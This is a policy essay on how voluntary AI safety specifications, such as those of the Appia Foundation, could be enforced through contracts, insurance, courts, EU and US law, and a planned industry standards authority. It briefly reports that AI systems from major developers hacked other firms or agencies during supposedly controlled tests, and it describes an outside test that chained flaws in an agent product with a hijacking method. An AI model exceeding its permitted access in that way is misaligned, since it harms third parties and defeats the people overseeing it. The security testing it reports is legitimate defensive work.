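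SOC 2 reports also list what customers have to do themselves. Even perfect access controls at the provider won't help a bank that forgets to close a former employee's account. The customer's auditor should check that the customer is carrying out these duties before relying on the provider's controls. If the provider depends on another supplier, the report must make clear whether the audit covered that supplier. A bank that reads only the front page could easily miss that the audit left out the company holding its data.

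The comparison with AI works best for the cloud host in the loan case. Encryption or a locked data centre protects a bank and a toy shop in much the same way, so one audit can serve both. A model's behaviour depends much more on what the customer does with it. An auditor who samples 50 access requests learns something about the next one, but an auditor who sees 50 good answers about mortgages learns little about how the model will handle a business loan after the integrator adds a new tool.

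Appia's members already plan to specify what each certificate covers, and they could borrow the practice of listing what the customer must do. The developer's report might cover only English text and one dated version of the model, without fine-tuning, and require anyone who adds tools to repeat the tests for hidden instructions. A bank that accepts photographs of payslips would then know before buying that it needed to test how the model handles them, or ask the integrator to do so.

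## What makes companies follow a voluntary specification?

A company can usually keep selling a product that ignores a safety specification, so somebody else has to give it a reason to comply. By contrast, programmers already have a reason to follow the MCP specification, because a tool that ignores it doesn't connect to anything.

A company needs a stronger reason to follow a specification that demands more of it. Keeping a log of every test attempt might take a few engineers a few weeks, and a complaint from one large customer could be enough to make a company do it. Holding back a finished model for a month could cost a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Its managers would accept that delay only if they cared enough about the risk to give up the money, or if refusing were likely to cost more.

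### Customers' contracts

A contract can make a voluntary specification binding. If a supplier promises a bank that its product conforms and the product doesn't, the bank can claim damages or end the contract. SOC 2 reports spread largely this way. American law doesn't generally require cloud companies to have one, but many large customers refuse to buy without one.

Contracts already lead some companies to follow voluntary AI standards. Through its supplier programme, for instance, Microsoft asks certain suppliers of AI for sensitive uses to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Appia has no specification yet, so nobody can require companies to follow one.

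Buyers mostly pay for protection against their own losses, so a bank that uses an AI loan assistant, for example, has little reason to pay extra for tests for weapons risks. Small customers also have to accept a frontier developer's standard terms, because there are few developers to choose from.

Contracts have no effect on a model that nobody has bought yet, and some of the worst incidents so far happened at that stage. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all admitted that their programs hacked other firms or government agencies during tests that were supposed to be controlled.

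### Government purchasing

Governments are large customers with a duty to the public, so they could require safety measures that a bank would not pay for. For example, a company selling cloud services to American federal agencies generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks the service against security controls from NIST. Circular A-119, which tells agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards, applies to their purchasing as well as their regulations.

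Federal buyers already put conditions on language models. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to include contract terms requiring models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. But no general federal purchasing rule appears to require a frontier safety specification. If one did, a later president could replace it about as easily as the 2025 order, and a defence ministry that wanted the most capable model might ask for an exception.

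### Insurance

An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a specification, or charge it more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, arranges audits against it and offers insurance to companies that pass. Armilla's membership suggests that insurers could use Appia's criteria in a similar way. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, gave companies a reason to seek such cover in January 2026, when it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

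Suppose an integrator pays $200,000 a year for insurance and certification costs $30,000. A 20% discount for being certified would save it $40,000, so certification would pay for itself. The same discount would not affect a frontier developer's decision about whether to delay a release. Insurance also provides the weakest incentive for the most severe risks, because policies have limits. An insurer whose payout is capped at $25 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one.

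### Courts and reasonable care

People harmed by a product can sue its maker for negligence, which broadly means failing to take reasonable care. American courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but the court found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a whole industry could have "unduly lagged" in adopting an available device.

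If most developers followed a published test procedure, a developer that skipped it would have to explain why. Following the procedure would help in court but would not guarantee a win, since a judge could find the whole industry too lax. Specifications can create this legal pressure even for companies that never agreed to them. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, similarly told AFP that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside".

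Courts have begun to hear lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to people's deaths, but none appears to have judged an AI developer by a consortium's safety specification. A company that falsely advertised conformity to one would face a more immediate risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims.

Liability also gives companies a reason to keep a specification vague. An injured person's lawyer can later quote any sentence containing "shall" in court, and the lawyers of Appia's members will presumably notice this. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit weakens as the possible harm grows.

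### Standards in EU law

Appia's documents would have no special status under the EU's AI Act, even if every developer in Europe followed them. Article 40 reserves that status for harmonised standards. To create one, the European Commission asks the European standards organisations, such as CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on particular legal requirements. Their committees draft and adopt it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, authorities must presume that a product conforming to the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

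Adoption by ISO and IEC would not give Appia's members this presumption either. CEN and CENELEC often adopt international texts as European standards, but a text gives the presumption only if it fits the Act's requirements and the Commission cites it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, fits poorly because it is about organisations, whereas the Act's requirements for high-risk systems mostly concern the system itself.

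The harmonised standards being prepared are mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The standards are late. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties these standards support from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Frontier developers' duties under the Act began earlier, on 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

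Until a harmonised standard is available, Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than a legal presumption, but it gives developers a known way to satisfy the regulator. Those that don't use the code must show compliance by other adequate means. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* counts it among the potentially important efforts to set standards for frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

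Under these rules, a developer could still present an Appia test procedure as one of the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 calls for. The Commission might well accept it, but it wouldn't have to. In most cases, the code also expects developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent outside evaluators, who could use the same procedure.

### American state laws

Texas comes closest to the European approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. An Appia specification might one day qualify as such a framework. But the law mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, so this protection has little to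 do with frontier testing.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, but it doesn't name any. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it uses only a few. But a developer that states in its framework that it follows a particular specification would have to do so or publish a change. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

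New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company at the revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and one with revenue of $20 billion earns it in 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $600 million. New York's law may be enough to make developers file reports, but a company that stood to lose a month of sales by complying could treat the fine as a minor expense.

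*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. If auditors could check a developer only against its own framework, a weak framework would make the audit easy. A shared specification could at least establish which records auditors sample and what counts as a failure. Appia's members have about a year to write one before the first audits.

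Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Such a regulator could draw on industry documents without being bound by them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and would never allow it to lower them. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy employee, would let private bodies develop standards close to daily practice, but wants Congress to fine companies that violate a specific set of them.

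### The White House accord

Federal policy currently relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord of less than 400 words with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for breaking it. AFP notes that Elon Musk described the arrangement as executives "grading each other's homework", and that Microsoft did not sign.

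The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to form an internal safety team and announce how they will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

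The companies can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but what the auditor then examines matters far more. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit industry, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careful audit firms will otherwise lose work to less thorough ones. An open specification for these audits would help with this problem. Appia doesn't have one ready, so the auditors may start with six companies' separate internal standards and six ideas of what an audit includes.

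### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the companies that signed the accord were already planning a body of their own. The idea gained support after a government export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

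On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. The body would need scarce experts and large amounts of computing power, and industry would provide most of the money.

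Under the proposal, any developer whose model passed certain benchmark thresholds would count as a frontier lab. At first, these labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and signs of deception, among other things. It would initially draw on the labs' advice for the tests, but would later build its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train for them. Once the process proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass before being released in the United States. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that he hoped to see the body working before the end of the year.

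Other executives supported Hassabis's plan, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's, which calls for a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block model releases from the start.

The administration considered a version close to Hassabis's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a July summary in Chinese of Bloomberg's reporting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta raised objections in an August phone call with Trump. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that he did not ask Trump to drop the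 plan but argued that the people appointed should share the president's light-touch approach. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled without enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking privately before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic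 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority's reported tasks overlap with what OpenAI hopes to get from Appia. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the plan, says the authority would turn the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into concrete standards, support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now does. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The authority does not appear to have launched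 by early December.

### What FINRA has that the labs' authority lacks

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) says it makes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. An authority formed by AI labs could in principle do much the same for AI, but FINRA's members obey it mainly because the law backs it.

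The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one such firms can join. FINRA can demand a member's records and can fine, suspend or expel the member. A firm that leaves or is expelled generally has to stop doing business with the public.

The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but warns that public members can drift towards other interests over time. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not lawfully use that power alone.

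The labs' authority would have no such law behind it, at least at first. If it told OpenAI to delay a model, OpenAI could refuse, or resign from the authority, and release the model anyway. The authority could publicise the refusal, which might matter to customers and regulators. It might also require members to sign contracts with agreed fines. But a developer that expected to fail would be the least likely to sign, and a developer outside the authority would have no obligations.

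Stronger private sanctions could be illegal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the US Supreme Court ruled against dress makers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copied designs. Their guild had its own inspectors, hearings and fines, and the court objected to it as an "extra-governmental agency". An AI authority whose members cut off cloud services to a developer that failed its tests would have a better purpose than the guild, but it could still face a legal challenge based on that case. A law that allowed such sanctions under a government agency's supervision would greatly reduce the risk.

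| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Appia Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None so far | A project under a non-profit's rules |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Apparently voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None planned | None |
| Power to inspect | Can demand members' records | Undecided | None announced |
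| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, which generally ends a broker's public business | Undecided | None announced |

An open specification foundation like Appia has even less power than the labs' authority might get. It has no inspectors and no announced way to punish anyone. If its steering committee created a certification mark, the foundation could restrict it to companies that passed an assessment and sue any that used it without permission. That would protect customers from false labels, but it would do nothing about a company that never wanted the mark.

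### How the two could fit together

A foundation's inability to enforce its specifications matters less if another body can enforce them. Appia's working groups could specify how to run a test and record the results, and the Standards Authority could decide which tests frontier developers must take, what result is good enough and who can act as an auditor. Congress or a regulator could then make membership compulsory and hear appeals. Governments would not have to write every test, and Appia's banks and manufacturers could refer to the same documents in their contracts.

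Under the rule on testing budgets in the author's earlier illustration, Appia would publish the procedure for comparing a model's success rate at two budgets. The authority would require every frontier developer to follow it and would send an approved auditor to recount the tokens. A developer that failed would have to correct its report or, if the law allowed, postpone the release. The procedure would be optional if there were no authority to require it. The authority, in turn, would need Appia because it would otherwise have to write a procedure itself, with no part for the rest of the supply chain.

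Appia and the authority would work at different speeds. Hassabis suggested updating evaluations about every quarter, whereas the Alliance for OpenUSD's approval stages take at least 185 days if run one after another. Appia would be better suited to the parts that change slowly, such as the test report format or the names for objects of conformity. The authority could keep the test questions and thresholds, which need to change often and sometimes stay secret.

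Experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, including a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, would separate specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation, each with its own funding. They want only neutral, non-industry money to pay for the documents that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Under that design, Appia's members could offer drafts and technical advice, but a body they didn't fund would decide the final requirements. Taxpayers or philanthropists would have to fund that body, and it would compete with the labs for the few people who can design such tests. Independence seems worth these drawbacks for the pass marks, since they decide whether a developer can release its model. Companies could safely write much of the rest, such as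 the file format for a test log.

Google and OpenAI belong to Appia and are helping to plan the authority, so they could keep the two bodies' documents consistent. Anthropic is involved only in the authority, and Microsoft belongs to Appia but is not one of the three companies planning the authority. Unless the two bodies agree early which of them will write each specification, a developer could face two specifications for the same test and choose the easier one.

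## What is gained by letting industry lead?

Governments could write the safety specifications they make compulsory, but supporters of industry-led bodies would rather have companies draft them, because developers know their models best and because a consortium can work quickly, serve many countries at once and publish its documents for free. These are good reasons to involve companies, though some of them don't justify giving companies all the votes.

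### What developers know

Developers see new abilities appear during training, see how people try to misuse their products, and know which of their own tests went wrong. Outsiders may never learn details like OpenAI's finding about GPT-5.5's harness unless the developer publishes them.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers use this knowledge to identify "precursory" capabilities, the simpler abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Companies would first seek agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, and bodies such as ISO and IEC would then complete the standard and have the final say. This order makes sense because developers have studied more generations of models than any official committee has.

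The argument assumes that developers notice their own mistakes, but outside testers have shown that they sometimes don't. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. With OpenAI's protections in place, the flaws seemed harmless until the testers combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

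The testers found these flaws without writing OpenAI's procedures, but they needed access. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the company gave it non-public details and switched off some protections so that it could examine others separately. Outsiders can also improve the methods, as the institute did by measuring the effect of larger token budgets.

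Such institutes could write the standards themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the steps they agreed on for evaluating a particular risk would become a standard if their governments then built those steps into regulation. The paper compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the same option, along with a proposed International AI Organisation that would write standards and monitor compliance.

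Developers could advise either kind of body without controlling it, so their knowledge is a strong reason to include them in the drafting but a weak reason to let them approve the final text. The strongest counterargument is that much outside testing still depends on their cooperation. A company that helps write a specification may share information it would withhold from a regulator, at least until a law requires disclosure.

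### How long specifications take

*Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, suggests that companies can use their expertise to develop and adjust standards when large international organizations might be too slow. The table compares some actual times.

| Document | Start | First publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA specification for media labels | Project launched, February 2021 | January 2022 | 11 months |
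| MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark | Working group announced, October 2023 | December 2024 | 14 months |
| OpenChain, for open-source licence compliance | 2014 | October 2016 | 22 to 33 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI | Probably around 2020 | December 2023 | Probably about 3 years |
| EN 18286, a European standard for quality management in AI | Commission request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |
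| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | First meeting, September 2024 | July 2025 | Just over 9 months |

The three consortium documents took less time than the two official standards, although OpenChain took almost as long. The start dates are not strictly comparable. C2PA's founders, for example, had already worked on media labels in two earlier projects. The European standard was also harder to write, because it had to match a law's requirements closely enough for companies to rely on it before a regulator.

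The European Commission organised the process that produced the Code of Practice, the fastest document in the table. Independent experts wrote the drafts and nearly 1,000 participants commented on them, but the experts could decide on the text without a vote among the companies. The code was about ten weeks late, yet it covers severe risks from frontier models, which none of the consortium documents covers in any depth. So a government that wants a quick result can appoint a small group of drafters instead of handing the work to industry.

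Appia's members would have to publish their first specification by May 2027 to match C2PA's time.

### The delays at CEN-CENELEC

CEN and CENELEC set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 in 2021, two years before the Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. They had planned to finish the standards by August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026.

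The committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025 involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries, alongside over 1,000 specialists on national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Many had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blamed the delay on complex subject matter, limited resources and the need for consensus in such a large group. In another post, Smith described heated arguments about working methods and who could take part.

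CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public consultation, national bodies would skip the usual formal vote, and the committee would save any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

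CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first of the standards to appear, in July 2026, six months ahead of an earlier timetable. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* gives the planned publication date as January 2027 and shows that the consultation opened seven weeks late, on 30 October 2025. The standard sets out how providers of high-risk AI should run a quality management system, including documentation and control over a product's life cycle. The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

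Under the original timetable, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August, about ten weeks before they could rely on even this first standard. Lawmakers postponed those rules in July, which also delayed the legal protections they provide. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

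The Commission wants to reduce the average development time for European standards from six years to four. Its October 2026 proposal would also allow wider use of specifications from outside organisations and let other standards bodies contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly, though this forecast may be optimistic because Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source. If Parliament and the Council agree to the proposal, an Appia specification might one day reach EU law more directly than it can now.

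### Why rivals take time to agree

A consortium also needs consensus, and commercial interests can make consensus harder to reach. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) examined this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for the years 1993 to 2003, when the internet was becoming a big business.

The IETF publishes official standards and documents that it does not endorse. Both go through the same publication process, but companies have more reason to fight over the standards. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents to estimate how long publication would take without such fights. Simcoe measured commercial interest by each committee's "suit-to-beard" ratio, which is based on the share of participants from the private sector.

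Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the development of a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. Proposals from academics and non-profits took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because their authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

Simcoe's model helps explain the pattern. Each committee member sponsors a proposal, and the proposals can improve from one round to the next. The member with the best one offers it to the others, possibly with a concession such as a cheap patent licence. Another member accepts if

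π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

Here, π(x, 0) is what that member gains when someone else's proposal, of quality x, becomes the standard. The winner gives up b in the concession, but the recipient gets only a fraction γ of that value. On the right, βV is the value of waiting for another round, discounted for the delay.

Suppose three companies would each gain 6 from accepting a rival's proposal now but expect 8 from waiting, so each needs concessions worth 2 to accept. The rival must give up 6 in total if concessions keep their full value, or 12 if they lose half of it (γ = 0.5). If the rival would gain 16 from the standard and also expects 8 from waiting, it would give up 6, because it would still have 10. It would refuse to give up 12, because that would leave it with only 4, and the companies would keep negotiating.

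Some of this waiting is useful because the proposals improve. In the model, the committee waits too long only if winning brings a private benefit and concessions lose value on the way.

Both conditions could hold at Appia. If one developer's test method became the specification, its rivals would have to rebuild their testing software and it would not. It could offer them a free licence, but that would be little help to a company that had to discard years of test results. Safety requirements may cause longer delays than the standards Simcoe studied, because everyone in Simcoe's model benefits from a better standard, whereas a safety requirement can reduce a developer's sales.

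Even if the members agree quickly, they may settle on a method too early. A question-and-answer test standardised in 2023, for example, would miss much of what models can now do with tools. Similarly, *Embodied AI* points out that testers increasingly rely on statistics because they can't try every situation a robot will meet. Drafters could reduce this risk by publishing early specifications as provisional, with an expiry date. That would keep some of the benefit of speed without making buyers depend on an outdated test for years.

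### One specification for many countries

Countries can disagree about what AI companies must do and still accept the same evidence. For example, an auditor in Illinois, a regulator in Brussels and a customer in Tokyo might all want a complete log of a developer's tests. If Appia specified the log once, the developer would not have to prepare three versions. This argument for a shared standard is strongest for records and technical terms, which depend less on local law than decisions about acceptable risk do.

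An international standard may not satisfy every jurisdiction's law. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when European committees were drafting EN 18286, but it did not match the AI Act's requirements, so they wrote a separate standard for quality management. They are also adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, with publication planned for January 2028, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. A company that sells worldwide may therefore need both. Appia could still help by identifying records that satisfy the two standards.

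Appia's members come from a small part of the world. The thirteen companies have their headquarters in eight rich countries: four in the United States, two each in Japan and France, and one each in Britain, Canada, Germany, Norway and Sweden. Nemko Digital says the members come from Europe, North America and Asia, but both Asian members are Japanese.

Ant Group and Alibaba do take part in the Agentic AI Foundation's work, and Chinese companies have a commercial interest in making their agents work with other companies' software. They have less reason to adopt a safety specification that American developers, but no Chinese ones, helped to write. China also has its own cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists among the country's counterparts to an AI safety institute. An Appia specification might have to compete with TC260's documents.

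Official bodies do somewhat better at including a range of countries. China's national standards body can vote in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and ISO has members in more than 160 countries, though many cannot afford to send experts to every meeting. The international network of AI safety institutes that first met in November 2024 included Kenya but not China.

A firm in Nairobi could use a free Appia specification without joining, so the specification might spread much further than the membership. But who participates also affects what it requires. Drafters in rich countries might require safeguard tests only in English, for example, and a model could pass them while giving dangerous answers in Swahili. Someone who works in Swahili would be more likely to notice the omission before the vote.

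### Free documents and paid standards

Appia's clearest advantage over the official bodies is free publication. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 even for a draft of EN 18286 (DIN, 2026).

A company about to spend tens of thousands of euros on certification would hardly notice the price of a standard. The price matters more to a student, a journalist or a volunteer software project, especially if they need several standards to understand one requirement. Copyright also limits how much of a paid standard critics can quote. If a specification is free, anyone can send a colleague a link to it and point to the sentence that is wrong.

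Appia's advantage may shrink in Europe. The Commission's October proposal would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, following rulings by the European Court of Justice. It would also strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, academics and civil society.

Official bodies also have problems with openness during drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for greater transparency in the development of the AI standards on 27 November 2026. It also reports that the complainant had previously questioned the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. Appia could easily do better by publishing its drafts and the reasons for its decisions.

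If a free Appia criterion cites an ISO standard, small firms would still have to buy the standard to read the requirement. The working group could avoid this by explaining the requirement in its own words, since copyright generally protects a standard's wording and not its ideas. But if ISO later revised the standard, a company could satisfy Appia's version without satisfying ISO's, so the group would have to check its explanations after every revision.

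Small firms also have to pay for the work a specification requires. Anyone could read a rule like the earlier one on testing budgets for free, but running the tests would be expensive. A small integrator would benefit more from reusing its supplier's test results than from saving €150 on a document.

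## What can go wrong when industry leads?

The companies that know most about frontier models also have to pay for whatever a safety specification requires. Critics of industry-led bodies therefore expect weak rules, or rules that mainly burden competitors. They also worry that private standards will replace laws, and that company engineers will decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

### Rules that change very little

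Suppose five developers want to agree on a minimum testing period for new models before release, and they currently test for one, two, four, six and ten weeks respectively. Each votes only for a minimum it already meets. If the vote must be unanimous, they will settle on one week. Under the three-quarters rule of the Alliance for OpenUSD, four of the five have to agree, so the longest minimum that can pass is two weeks. That is less than half their average of 4.6 weeks, and only one company would have to test for longer. Critics of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, have long made a similar complaint.

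The White House accord of September 2026 partly fits this pattern. Most signatories had already published safety frameworks describing the kind of internal controls they promised, although hiring an outside auditor goes further.

A company can also choose which body to ask for approval. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes the trade-off it faces. A tough body is more likely to refuse, but its approval is more likely to persuade users.

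Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the mathematics. Users who adopt a standard gain

U = a + b + c

Here, a is the strength that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that only the standards body discovers, and c is the value of any concession by the sponsor, such as a free patent licence. The body endorses the standard if

a + b + c + απ ≥ 0

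where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the body gives to it. A body with α = 0 considers only the users. Users know each body's leanings and adopt an endorsed standard only if they expect to gain, or at least not to lose.

For example, a developer wants other companies to adopt its method of testing AI agents. Switching is a nuisance, so a = −4. The method's hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, the developer would gain 6 from adoption, and it offers no concessions. The developer can choose among three standards bodies.

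| Body | α | Lowest hidden quality it endorses | Chance of endorsement | Users' average gain if they adopt | Developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 4 | 30% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Balanced | 1 | −2 | 60% | 0 | 3.6 |
| Lenient | 1.5 | −5 | 75% | −1.5, so they refuse | 0 |

The developer goes to the balanced body, whose approval is just credible enough. It could do slightly better by going to the lenient body and offering users a free licence, which is worth 1.5 to them and costs the developer 1. Users would then break even with the lenient body's approval, and the developer's expected profit would be 3.75.

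If users already liked the method (a = 2), the developer could go to the lenient body without making any concessions. That body would approve the method whatever its hidden quality, and users would adopt it anyway. Lerner and Tirole found more generally that more attractive standards have friendlier certifiers and come with fewer concessions to users. This is discouraging for frontier safety, because customers already want the leading models very much.

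Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They gave each body up to four points for features that tend to favour sponsors: being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by simple majority, and being founded after 1995. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the others. Bodies that were friendlier to sponsors tended to demand fewer concessions (a correlation of −0.53).

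So bodies that lean towards sponsors seem to ask less of them. But the study covered patent rules, which are easier to count than safety requirements, and the relationship was weaker in fields with few competing bodies. Appia would get at least two of the four points, one because all its members so far are companies and one for its age, though age means little for a body founded in 2026.

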